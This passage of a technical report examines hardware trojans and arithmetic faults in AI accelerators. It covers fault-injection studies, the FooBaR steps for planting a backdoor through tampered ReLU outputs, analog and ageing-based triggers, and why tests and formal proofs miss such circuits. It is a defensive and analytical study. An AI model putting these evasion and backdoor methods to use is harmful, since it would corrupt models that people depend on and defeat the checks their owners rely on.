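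This failure shows that errors in the last bit can ruin a training run if they line up with the gradients. It doesn't show that an attacker could arrange this in advance, because the alignment depended on which channels and attention heads the model had developed during training. Qiu and Yao also studied only one type of failure in one family of models. But if a trojan caused similar damage, its victims might well blame ordinary training instability, as users did with this failure for two years.

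### DeepSeek's 8-bit sums

DeepSeek found a larger error in the sums of Nvidia's H800 GPU. The GPU's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running sum when they multiplied 8-bit numbers. In a test with random matrices and 4,096 products per sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) adds that the tensor core aligns 32 products by their largest exponent, keeps 13 bits after the binary point, and cuts off the rest. In such a format, a sum that has reached 4,096 can grow only in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.4 has no effect. Cutting off bits also biases sums of positive numbers downward.

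DeepSeek addressed this by moving the partial sum to an ordinary 32-bit register after every 128 products. With this change and finer scaling of the 8-bit numbers, the loss of two smaller models stayed within 0.25% of the bfloat16 loss over about a trillion tokens of training.

The 2% figure measures error in a matrix product, and the harm to a trained model could be much smaller or larger. The episode is partly discouraging for an attacker, because a capable customer measured the sums, noticed the error and worked around it. But *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that some 8-bit training software still used the limited precision by default.

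### Training on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained language models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrong results without raising an error. They paired each with a healthy machine and made the software deterministic, so any difference in their results had to come from the hardware.

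On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values in the forward pass of the attention layers were wrong, while some other machines made no errors in this test. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large. Even so, the error in the gradients was small. When the researchers copied the correct weights back after every step, the length of the error vector was never more than 5.1% of the length of the true gradient.

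Without this correction, the weights drifted steadily from those on the healthy machine, but the loss curves during pre-training were nearly identical. On one machine, the weights showed no difference for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only start the drift and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast it proceeds.

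They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most models from the faulty machines were about as accurate as those from the healthy one, and their answers differed no more than those of two healthy-machine models trained on the same data in different orders. The exception was a model whose loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task. It got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 90.79% for the healthy machine's model. The loss jumped in a similar way on two other machines, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

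### Simulated faults

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions while it trained small Llama-type models, to find out which errors do the most harm. Only flips in exponent bits, not sign or mantissa bits, had a measurable effect on the loss.

This fits the difference between bias and noise. A flipped mantissa bit raises some numbers and lowers others, so the errors largely cancel, whereas the rounding errors in FlashAttention mostly had the same sign. The comparison is inexact because Altenbernd and colleagues ran this test for only 1,000 steps and corrupted a small part of the GPU, while the rounding errors affected every chip for thousands of steps.

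The backward pass was far more sensitive than the forward pass, because its errors go straight into the weight update. Faults in a backward product had this effect on the 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps:

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| One in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One in 100 | 4.33 |
| One in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, an injected fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The faults targeted the backward-pass products and exponent bits where errors did the most harm without crashing the run.

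| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The differences look small, but they set training back by about 3,000 to 4,000 steps.

Many training programs use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. Clipping prevented the worst damage in these experiments. But if a single value makes the length infinite, the program divides by infinity and every gradient becomes zero. In a job with thousands of chips, one bad chip could therefore waste the work of all the others for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues predict this from the formula, but their own experiments used one GPU.

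In a 2023 study, He and colleagues simulated 2.9 million brief faults in an accelerator based on Nvidia's open NVDLA design. In 82% to 90% of the training runs, depending on the network, the final accuracy was about the same as without a fault. The rest crashed, produced "not a number" codes or lost accuracy for a long time. In a related study of about 100,000 runs with a bit stuck permanently at 0 or 1, 93% to 95% ended with little or no loss of accuracy.

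Some of the lasting damage came from Adam's running averages of earlier gradients. If one gradient is a million times its usual size and nothing clips it, Adam with common settings first moves the weight the wrong way for a few dozen steps. Its estimate of the gradient's typical size is then about 30,000 times too high, so the weight almost stops changing. The estimate takes roughly 20,000 steps to return to normal. He and colleagues saw this pattern, with accuracy falling over 10 to 100 steps and then staying low.

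In another outcome, accuracy looked normal on the training data but fell on test data. The fault had corrupted a batch normalization layer's running average, which the network uses only after training. Image classifiers often have such layers, but language models usually don't.

### Crashing, weakening or steering a model

Crashing a training run is easy. Both fault-injection studies produced "not a number" codes by flipping high exponent bits, and any trojan that can do the same could stop a job whenever the attacker chose. The owner would notice at once and could go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The crash would cause delay and expense but give the attacker no influence over the finished model.

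Arithmetic errors alone can also lower a model's quality. The simulated faults did so in small models, and one faulty machine ruined a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker would have to do enough damage to matter without engineers noticing. No one seems to have shown that this is possible in a large training run, where engineers can compare the loss with the value predicted from smaller models.

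Planting a chosen behaviour is much harder, and there is no published demonstration of it through arithmetic alone. The closest is Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *FooBaR*, who simulated faults in the ReLU units of small networks that read MNIST digits. Their attack on a network with 128 neurons in its first hidden layer worked as follows:

1. The attacker picks a target digit, such as 8, and some of the neurons.
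2. During training, whenever the network sees an 8, the attacker forces these neurons to output zero. The attack did this for half of the 8s, chosen at random.
3. The network learns to treat zeros from these neurons as a sign of an 8.
4. After training, the attacker reads out the weights of the chosen neurons and calculates an image that makes them all output zero.

These images looked like noisy icons rather than digits. Between 60% and 100% of them fooled the network, even when the attacker had tampered with as few as 25 neurons. Accuracy on genuine digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for an ordinary network. Once the network was trained, the attack no longer needed tampered hardware.

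The payload, a ReLU that outputs zero, would be simple to build into a chip. Triggering it at the right time is harder, because the attacker has to know when the chip is processing an image of an 8. Breier and colleagues assume an attacker who watches the training data, but a trojan in a multiplier or ReLU unit receives only numbers, and nothing in them marks an image as an 8 or a sentence as a request for medical advice.

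This is even harder with a language model. As with the spike channels, the attacker can't know in advance which channels will represent a particular idea. Each weight's gradient is also a sum over all the tokens in a batch, more than 500,000 in the GPT-2 runs above. To teach the model something specific, the trojan would need to coordinate changes to millions of weights and adjust their direction as the model learns.

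An attacker could publish text that contains a rare pattern and design the trojan to react to it. But someone who can slip text into the training data can already try to plant a backdoor with the text alone, so the trojan would add effort without an obvious benefit.

A trojan might be able to train very crude behaviours into a model through the output layer, because each logit there belongs to a known token. Suppose the hardware always added 1 to one token's logit during training. The model would learn to compensate by lowering that logit by about 1. On clean chips, the token's odds would then be too low by a factor of about 2.7. This follows from the softmax equation, but no one appears to have tested it. The trojan would also need to detect when the chip was computing that logit.

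The same reasoning applies to any constant error that the model can learn to offset. A model trained on tampered chips might work well on those chips but badly on others, so testing the finished model on another company's chips could expose the problem.

### What would the owner notice?

Loss curves show crashes and sudden jumps, but the faulty machines in the study by Ma and colleagues changed the weights without visibly changing the curve. A payload present in every chip would be harder to spot, because the owner would have no clean curve to compare against.

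Crashes are also common enough to hide a few malicious ones. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware failures. With eight GPUs per server, this is about nine interruptions a day.

Engineers can learn little about the cause of a failure from a successful restart. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. If a trojan's trigger depended on a rare combination of operands, a restart that changed the order of the data would probably prevent the failure from recurring. If the restart repeated exactly the same calculations, the run would fail again at the same step, and engineers might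 suspect a software bug or a bad batch of data.

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that recomputes a training step when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. It slowed training by about 1% and returned the final loss in all three models to the level without faults. In these tests, however, the fault was always off during the recomputation. A trojan triggered by particular operands could act again and give the same wrong result, and a small constant bias would not cause a jump for the detector to find.

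Engineers can also repeat part of a run on another machine. Engineers on the 32,000-GPU job did this with a deterministic program that should produce the same checkpoint on every healthy server. Comparing the checkpoints exposes a defect in one server or a trojan in only some of the chips. If every chip contains the same trojan and it reacts the same way in each, the checkpoints will match but all be wrong.

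Switching to a different chip design removes this problem but makes an exact comparison impossible, because chips legitimately add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. After thousands of steps, such differences can lead to quite different weights.

The owner can still compare the average quality of models trained on two chip designs. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the loss of the smallest model varied by only about 0.006 between random seeds. Ten runs on each design should therefore reveal a difference in loss of about 0.01, if other differences between the chips and their software don't hide it. This test would detect a payload that is always active, but not one that activates only in a longer run, in a larger model or on a particular date.

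## How small can the malicious change be?

Published trojans range from several hundred added logic cells to none. Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six that tamper with a model's weights (*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*). Yang, Hicks and colleagues hid an analog trojan in an ordinary processor (*A2*, 2016). Heidary and Joardar made theirs by only moving wires (*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, 2026). The table compares the overheads reported in these and earlier demonstrations.

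| Trojan | Added logic | Share of the design | Added power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logits, MNIST (Ahmed and colleagues) | 850–922 lookup tables | 6.2–6.7% | −9 to −2 mW | Built, FPGA |
| Altered logits, CIFAR-10 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 211–635 lookup tables | 0.8–2.5% | −11 to +3 mW | Built, FPGA |
| Tampered weights (Grimsholm and colleagues) | up to 136 lookup tables | about 0.30% | under 25 mW | Built, FPGA |
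| Neuron that never stops firing (*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*) | 62 lookup tables | 0.14% | 1 mW | Built, FPGA |
| HAMLOCK (Amgain and colleagues) | 71–100 µm² | 0.003–0.1% | 0.008–0.024 mW | Design software, 45 nm |
| Hidden second network (Li and colleagues) | one wire and one OR gate | none on an FPGA | – | Simple simulation |
| Analog trigger (Yang and colleagues) | one gate | under 0.08% | at most 0.0005 mW | Manufactured chip, 65 nm |
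| Rewired adders (Heidary and Joardar) | none | none | – | Simulation, 22 nm |

### Why the percentages mislead

A trojan of fixed size takes up a smaller share of a larger chip. The HAMLOCK circuit for one neuron covers 71 square micrometres in each of three accelerators, which is 0.08% of the smallest accelerator's area and 0.003% of the largest's. The three-neuron version used 3.4% of the smallest design's power and 0.01% of the largest's.

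The smallest design reused its circuits heavily, which let it run VGG-16, a much bigger network than the LeNet that ran on the middle design. At 0.095 square millimetres, it can't have included storage for VGG-16's millions of weights, so a finished chip would be larger. On a data-centre chip of 800 square millimetres, the same trojan would cover about one part in 11 million of the area.

If a trojan sits in every cell of an array, its relative overhead doesn't shrink as the array grows. If each MAC had 1,000 gates and an attacker added 31 more to it, the overhead would be 3.1% for an array of any size.

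The design software also adds noise because it places and optimises the whole circuit afresh each time, and the side effects can be as large as the trojan. The periodic and persistent versions of the FINN trojan that raises one logit differ only in how they count, yet the gap between them was 4 lookup tables on the MNIST circuit and 424 on the CIFAR-10 circuit. All six MNIST versions appeared to use slightly less power than the clean design, although extra logic can't save power by itself.

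FPGA and custom-chip figures are also hard to compare. The OR gate in the attack by Li and colleagues needed no extra FPGA resources because it fitted into a logic block that the design already used. On a custom chip, it would add a gate to every tampered processing element.

### Adders that wear out early

The attack by Heidary and Joardar exploits the fact that numbers can be added in any order. A multiplier consists mostly of full adders, small circuits that add three bits and output a sum bit and a carry bit. Inputs of 1, 1 and 0 give a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1 in any order. Swapping two input wires therefore leaves the adder's function unchanged and adds no gates.

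The swap does change which transistors wear out. One kind of transistor, called PMOS, is on when its input is 0. While it is on, charge slowly gets trapped where the silicon meets the insulating layer above it. This raises the transistor's threshold, the voltage needed to switch it, so it switches more slowly. In the simulated chip, the supply is 0.8 volts and the threshold starts at 0.45 volts, which leaves 0.35 volts to drive the transistor. A 0.05-volt rise in the threshold would remove a seventh of that.

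Some wires in a multiplier carry 0 far more often than others. Each partial product is 1 only when two operand bits are both 1, so with random operands it is 0 75% of the time. When an adder in the first row adds two of these bits, its sum is 0 62.5% of the time and its carry is 0 about 94% of the time. An adder in the next row may receive one wire of each kind. If the attacker moves a transistor from the sum wire to the carry wire, it will be on 50% longer. Other transistors in the adder will be on for less time, but the multiplier can still run only as fast as the slowest part of its circuit.

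To choose the adders, Heidary and Joardar first find the multiplier's slowest paths. For each adder on a path, a program simulates ageing with all six possible input orders and picks the most harmful change. It repeats this until it reaches a limit on the number of tampered adders. The program requires no information about which AI model the chip will run.

They tested two kinds of multiplier. An array multiplier adds its partial products row by row, and a Wallace tree adds them in a tree. The 8-bit size is what bfloat16 needs for its mantissas, which have seven stored bits and an implied leading 1. After four simulated years, rewiring adders on the single slowest path caused this much delay on top of natural ageing:

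| Share of the path's adders rewired | Array multiplier | Wallace tree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 19% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% | 48% |

A slow path causes an error only if the result arrives after the clock tick. Heidary and Joardar assumed that the manufacturer had left enough time for four years of natural ageing, then counted the operand pairs that would take longer than that allowed. After four years, 3% of all pairs were too slow when one path in the array multiplier was rewired, and 16% were too slow when every path was. The 29% slowdown and the 16% figure come from different versions of the attack.

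Even a 3% rate would mean 30 million late products per second, at a billion multiplications per second with uniformly random operands. This count is approximate because a multiplication's delay also depends on the previous multiplication, as Ghandali and colleagues found with their slow paths.

With every path rewired, image classifiers lost an average of 51 percentage points of accuracy after four years, a graph network that classifies chemical compounds lost 26, and the language model BERT lost 14. BERT's smaller loss doesn't show that transformers resist the attack better, because the tasks had different numbers of classes. BERT was sorting sentences into positive and negative, and the graph network's task also had two classes, so guessing would get about half the answers right. Most of the image classifiers had ten classes, so their accuracy could drop much further before it reached the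 level of guessing.

Rewiring only the slowest path lowered one image classifier's accuracy by 40 points, compared with 55 for rewiring all paths. An attacker could therefore do most of the damage with far fewer changes for an inspector to find.

### How far to trust the ageing results

No one has measured the attack on a real chip. The results depend on a mathematical model of one kind of wear in one 22-nanometre process, and other processes or kinds of wear could give different numbers. *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported an average accuracy loss of 66% after four years, compared with 38% in the 2026 paper, which used a different mix of models.

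The timing margin matters even more. Heidary and Joardar set it exactly at the limit of natural ageing, so any further delay counts as an error. Real chips usually have some additional margin for heat and dips in the supply voltage. Many can also lower their clock speed or raise their voltage when they detect that they are slowing. In the simulated multipliers, a clock about 22% slower for the array and 32% slower for the Wallace tree would have been enough to absorb the extra delay on the rewired path, leaving the owner with a slower chip that still computed correctly. Whether a chip makes this adjustment depends on where its sensor is. A sensor that monitors a separate test circuit would detect only natural ageing and miss the extra delay in the multipliers.

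Early replacement would also limit the harm. Accuracy hardly changed in the first years because the margin absorbed the delay, so a data centre that replaced its accelerators within that time might never notice the attack. But chips in cars or industrial machines often stay in use for longer.

A full adder's inputs usually aren't equally fast, so rewiring them could slow a new multiplier too. An ordinary factory speed test might then reject the chip.

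Even if the attack worked as simulated, the attacker would have little control over it. The errors would begin when the transistors had aged enough, in every customer's chips and for every model. That could suit an attacker who wants to ruin a manufacturer's reputation, but not one who wants to cause a particular wrong answer.

### Trojans without added gates

Becker (2013) presented a trojan with "zero overhead" that adds no circuitry and instead alters the transistors themselves. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts. Becker's team changed the type of dopant in selected transistors, which can fix a signal at 0 or 1. The wires and gates stay where the designer put them. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors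 and on part of an encryption circuit.

The team expected the change to go undetected even under detailed optical inspection. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that dopant types are visible under an electron microscope or a focused ion beam. They demonstrated this on a chip that used the same principle to protect its design from copying. An inspector still has to open the chip and strip away its layers, which destroys it.

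This method suits a random number generator better than a multiplier. Weakened random numbers still look random, but a multiplier with a bit stuck at 0 gives wrong products all the time, and factory tests are designed to catch exactly this kind of defect. Yang and colleagues point out that dopant changes can only convert circuits that already exist, which makes it hard for the attacker to build a sophisticated trigger. Ghandali and colleagues partly solved this problem by slowing transistors instead of disabling them, so that only rare operands gave an error.

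### The analog trigger

Yang and colleagues took another route and kept the trigger but made it tiny. A digital trigger that counts events needs many gates. Their circuit, A2, counts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge:

1. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor.
2. The charge constantly leaks away, so occasional switching has no effect.
3. If the wire switches many times in quick succession, the voltage passes a threshold and the trojan fires.

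The trojan is connected to a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely cause. A malicious program divides by zero in a loop until the trojan sets one bit that gives the program full control of the processor.

The basic trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about the size of a large standard cell. A digital version with the same function took 91 cells and about 30 times the area. Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured, then tested ten chips at temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. The attack worked on all ten, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off.

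A2 is the strongest evidence in the table that a foundry could hide a working trojan in a finished layout, because it was built into a real chip. But moving it to an AI chip's multipliers would be difficult. About 3% of the wires in the processor almost never switched during a benchmark program, while the operand wires in a busy array switch constantly. A2's payload also sets only one bit, which was enough to take over the processor, but a single flipped bit in an accelerator seldom changes the network's answer.

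Later work looked for ways to detect such circuits from inside the chip. One example is *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018).

### Cover from manufacturing variation

Even Trojan-free chips of the same design differ in speed and power because small variations in doping and in the printed patterns make some transistors faster or leakier than others. Amgain and colleagues rely on these differences to hide HAMLOCK.

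Suppose the power use of clean chips varies with a standard deviation of 5%. The trojan in the spiking network raised power by 0.028%, or about 1/180 of that. For the average power of clean and tampered chips to differ by two standard errors, a tester would need to measure about 255,000 of each. The 3.4% increase from HAMLOCK on the smallest accelerator would take only about 18 of each. The tester also needs chips known to be clean, and there are none if the foundry has tampered with every chip.

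The analog trigger's effects are too small to measure even on one chip. Yang and colleagues estimate that the trigger uses at most 0.5 microwatts, while their measurements of the processor's power varied by ±3 microwatts. The trigger slows the wire it monitors by 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03% of the 4-nanosecond clock period.

Variation can also work against the attacker. At one low switching rate, the basic trigger could not fire on two of the ten A2 chips. In the adder attack, the slowest path may differ from chip to chip. Heidary and Joardar simulated 50,000 combinations of transistors and input patterns. After one year, rewiring one path added 13% to the array multiplier's maximum delay, compared with 16% when they assumed identical transistors and evenly distributed inputs.

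### Size, rarity and precision

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more complex trigger is harder to detect by testing but adds more circuitry for an inspector to find. A trigger that compares bits, however, needs little extra circuitry to make accidental activation much rarer. Matching 32 bits takes 31 two-input AND gates and matching 64 takes 63, plus inverters in both cases. If the operands are uniformly random, matching 64 bits instead of 32 lengthens the average wait for an accidental match from seconds to centuries.

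Counters take up more space. In the 65-nanometre library that Yang and colleagues used, a flip-flop, which stores one bit, is about six times as wide as a simple gate. A 56-bit counter, enough for 2.3 years, would need the space of about 340 gates for its flip-flops alone. The analog trigger doesn't need this space, but it counts only about a dozen events and loses the count within microseconds.

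A small circuit with a simple trigger may fire far too often. Frman and colleagues report an overhead of 0.3–0.4% for a trojan with a trigger probability of 10⁻⁵, and they call such a trigger extremely rare. If that probability applied to every clock tick, the trojan would fire 10,000 times a second at one billion ticks per second.

Precision requires the most added hardware. The FINN trojan's buffer for all ten logits probably accounts for much of its size. The overhead figures for HAMLOCK and the attack by Li and colleagues cover only the hardware part of each attack, because the rest is in the model's weights.

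Hiding the trojan can also make it bigger. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* notes that one altered core might stand out among identical ones. An attacker could put the trojan in every core and activate only one, but a 256-by-256 array of processing elements would then need 65,536 copies. Rewired adders avoid this problem because the same wiring can go into every cell without adding a gate.

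## Why can tests and proofs not settle whether the arithmetic is clean?

Testing can miss a trojan that activates only on inputs no one tried. A proof can cover every possible input, but it applies to a written description of the circuit, so it can miss a trojan that is present only in the silicon.

### How long would a complete test take?

The table assumes a billion tests per second and a tester who can feed inputs directly to the circuit. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives the example in the last row to explain why it tests only samples.

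| Circuit | Input bits | Time to try every input |
|---|---|---|
| int8 multiplier | 16 | 66 microseconds |
| bfloat16 multiplier | 32 | 4.3 seconds |
| int8 multiplier with a 32-bit accumulator | 48 | 3.3 days |
| bfloat16 multiplier with a 32-bit accumulator | 64 | 585 years |
| Sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers | 256 | about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

A multiplier alone is easy to test completely. Adding an accumulator makes complete testing impractical, because a trojan in a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit could react to the running sum as well as the operands. Splitting the tests among the 65,536 cells of a large array wouldn't help, since a correct result from one cell doesn't show that its neighbour is clean.

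If the circuit has memory, even a complete table of inputs and outputs doesn't prove it clean. With a hidden 56-bit counter, the same two operands could give the right product today and a wrong one in two years. Ruling this out by testing alone would mean trying all 2³² operand pairs of a bfloat16 multiplier at each of the 2⁵⁶ counts, which would take about 10 billion years.

Slow paths cause a milder version of this problem. Ghandali and colleagues found that a late result can depend on the previous multiplication. The tester would therefore have to try every operand pair after every other pair, which would again take 585 years for a bfloat16 multiplier.

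### What factory tests look for

Manufacturers test every chip, but mainly for defects. Their software typically reads the netlist, models each defect as one wire stuck at 0 or 1, and searches for an input pattern that would reveal the fault. For example, to find an AND gate whose output is stuck at 0, the tester sets both of the gate's inputs to 1. One pattern can check many wires, so a multiplier needs very few patterns compared with its 2³² operand pairs.

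If a foundry adds a trojan, its gates aren't in the netlist, so the test-generation software doesn't generate patterns to test them. A thousand patterns would then have about a one in 4 million chance of matching a 32-bit trigger. If the trojan is already in the netlist, the software does generate patterns to test its gates and may trigger it. But the software also calculates the expected answers from that netlist, so the tampered chip's wrong product matches the expected answer and the chip passes.

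Islam and colleagues note that engineers can run security tests on a finished chip at full speed but can observe little of what happens inside it. Security checks on the design before manufacture find problems earlier but don't scale well to large designs.

### The Pentium bug

In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip calculated quotients two bits at a time using a lookup table, and five of the table's entries were 0 when they should have been 2. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

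Intel estimated that the Pentium's division bug would give a wrong result in one in 9 billion random divisions. A Pentium could do one or two million divisions a second, so a program dividing random numbers on a finished chip would probably have hit the bug within a few hours. The program would have needed the correct answers to notice it. Simulations of an unfinished design run far more slowly, so random tests had little chance of finding the bug before manufacture.

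Intel set aside $475 million for replacements and related costs after the 1994 Pentium division bug. Chip makers then began to rely more on formal proof. Researchers working with AMD soon used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division routine of AMD's K5 processor was correct, and Intel later proved its own floating-point circuits correct. Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, still cite the cost of the 1994 bug as a reason to verify arithmetic formally.

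### Why general-purpose provers struggle with multipliers

One early method used binary decision diagrams, which represent each output bit of a circuit as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. If the questions always come in the same order and the software merges identical parts, two circuits that compute the same function get identical charts.

The chart for an adder stays small when the questions take the bits of both numbers in order from the lowest up, because only the carry has to be tracked. A middle bit of a product depends on many combinations of input bits, so its chart must separate far more cases. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the chart for a middle product bit grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the questions.

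Another method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To compare two multipliers, engineers give both the same inputs and add a circuit called a miter, which outputs 1 if any of their output bits differ. If the solver shows that no input produces a 1, the multipliers are equivalent.

A resolution-based solver builds a proof by repeatedly combining two statements into a third. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it concludes "A or B". It can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proved that for the associative law, (xy)z = x(yz), the length of that proof grows exponentially with the number of bits. The result covers the most common multiplier designs.

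The theorem describes long-run growth. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than the fourth root of the number of bits, so it gives no useful minimum for a 64-bit circuit. For another law, xy = yx, shorter proofs exist, but their best known length grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of bits, and 64⁶ is about 69 billion. Solvers usually don't find these proofs. Liew also cites tests on multiplier problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, in which a leading modern solver did no better than one from twenty years earlier.

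### Proof by algebra

A more successful method represents each gate as an equation. If we treat 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers, then x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x XOR y (which is 1 if exactly one input is 1) is x + y − 2xy.

Consider a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, 2a₁ + a₀ and 2b₁ + b₀. Four AND gates compute s₀ = a₀b₀, p = a₁b₀, q = a₀b₁ and r = a₁b₁. Two half adders, which each add two bits, do the rest:

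- The first adds p and q, giving the sum bit s₁ = p + q − 2pq and the carry c = pq.
- The second adds r and c, giving s₂ = r + c − 2rc and s₃ = rc.

The circuit is correct if 8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ always equals (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀). The software starts at the outputs and works backwards, replacing each signal with its equation:

1. 8s₃ + 4s₂ becomes 8rc + 4r + 4c − 8rc, or 4r + 4c.
2. 4c + 2s₁ becomes 4pq + 2p + 2q − 4pq, or 2p + 2q.
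3. The total is now 4r + 2p + 2q + s₀, or 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀. Subtracting the correct product leaves 0, which completes the proof.

Suppose a trojan forces s₀ to 0 when all four input bits are 1, so that 3 × 3 gives 8. The equation for s₀ becomes a₀b₀ − a₀a₁b₀b₁, and the calculation ends with −a₀a₁b₀b₁ instead of 0. This remainder is nonzero only for 3 × 3, so it identifies the trigger exactly. A trojan triggered by only one of the 2¹²⁸ input pairs of a 64-bit multiplier would also leave a remainder, so a completed proof would detect it despite its rare trigger.

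The proof is hard to complete for a large multiplier because the expression can grow to millions of terms before they cancel. Many of these terms contain the product of a half adder's sum and carry bits. This product is always 0 because the two bits are never both 1, but the software has to recognise this early. It therefore looks for adders first. A full adder with inputs x, y and z, sum s and carry c always satisfies 2c + s = x + y + z, which has no products that could multiply into more terms.

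Design software that optimises a netlist often merges gates from neighbouring adders, which makes the adders hard to find. TalisMan2.0, the tool described in *Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026), deals with this by sampling values from part of the circuit and guessing a linear equation that fits them. A SAT solver then tries to prove the equation. If the tool can't find a suitable equation, it goes back to replacing signals gate by gate.

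### What current tools can prove

The processor designer Arm combines several methods. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (Manjrekar, 2025) describes an addition to Arm's process that automates the proof for the part of a multiplier that adds the partial products. The table compares its speed with results for complete circuits from TalisMan2.0 and Arisca, the tool by Li, Li and Xu.

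| Tool | Circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's addition to ACL2 | Adder trees of 64-by-64-bit multipliers | Under 1 second |
| TalisMan2.0 | 207 multipliers of 32 to 128 bits | All proved, each within 300 seconds |
| Arisca | 310 multipliers of 64 bits | All proved |
| Arisca | The same 310 after optimisation by two different methods | 277 and 222 proved |
| Arisca | MAC with 63-bit and 65-bit operands and a 128-bit addend | 2.44 seconds |
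| Arisca | Sum of 16 products of 8-bit integers | 0.31 seconds |

The last circuit has 256 input bits, the same number as the last circuit in the table of test times. Testing every input would take 4 × 10⁶⁰ years, while the proof took a third of a second.

These results are for integer circuits. Arisca accepts only specifications made of additions and multiplications, which rules out floating-point rounding, exponentials and reciprocal square roots. Arm's wider process can handle floating-point designs, but engineers have to write a separate model of each one. All 207 circuits in the TalisMan2.0 tests were correct, so the tests don't show how quickly the tool would find a trojan.

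Proof tools also contain bugs. Li and colleagues report that one older program rejected correct multipliers and that another sometimes corrupted the circuit while simplifying it. A proof is more trustworthy if the tool outputs its steps for a separate program to check. Hofstadler and colleagues list this feature as future work for their tool.

### What an equivalence proof covers

An equivalence proof can catch only differences between the two descriptions it compares. At Arm, engineers write a model of the RTL in a restricted form of C++, and an equivalence checker proves that the two match. ACL2 then proves that the model meets a mathematical definition of the operation. A later check compares the RTL with the netlist.

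If every proof succeeds on a clean design, the table shows which step should detect a trojan that changes a multiplier's products.

| Where the attacker makes the change | RTL against mathematical definition | Netlist against RTL |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Detected | Missed, because both contain it |
| Netlist | Missed | Detected |
| Layout or foundry | Missed | Missed |
| The definition and the RTL together | Missed | Missed |

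The last row matters little for integer multiplication, because the correct definition is well known. But for a floating-point sum or an approximate exponential, the reference may be a long program written by the company that wrote the RTL. If an insider put the same trojan into both, the proof would succeed. A buyer who licenses a ready-made multiplier may have only the supplier's RTL to compare the netlist with.

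Both checks also miss changes that affect only timing. Heidary and Joardar's rewired adders compute the same function as the originals, and so do Ghandali and colleagues' circuits with slowed transistors. An equivalence proof shows no difference because it does not account for gate delays. Engineers check those delays with separate timing software, but a foundry can slow a transistor after the design has passed that check.

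In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported a small, legitimate change to the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplier. The chip's designers verified that the new version still worked correctly and included it in an upcoming processor.

An equivalence check suits an edit like this because the old and new versions should compute the same function. A complete check against the old circuit would have found any trigger the AI had added, but not a trojan that was already in the old circuit. The check would also be less useful for an edit that deliberately changed the rounding, because the two versions would then be expected to differ.

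### Counters need unbounded proofs

Most equivalence checkers match each register in one description of a circuit with a register in the other, then compare the logic between registers. If an attacker adds a counter to the netlist but the RTL is clean, the checker reports the counter's registers as unmatched. It does not flag a counter that was already in the RTL, because both descriptions then contain the same registers and logic.

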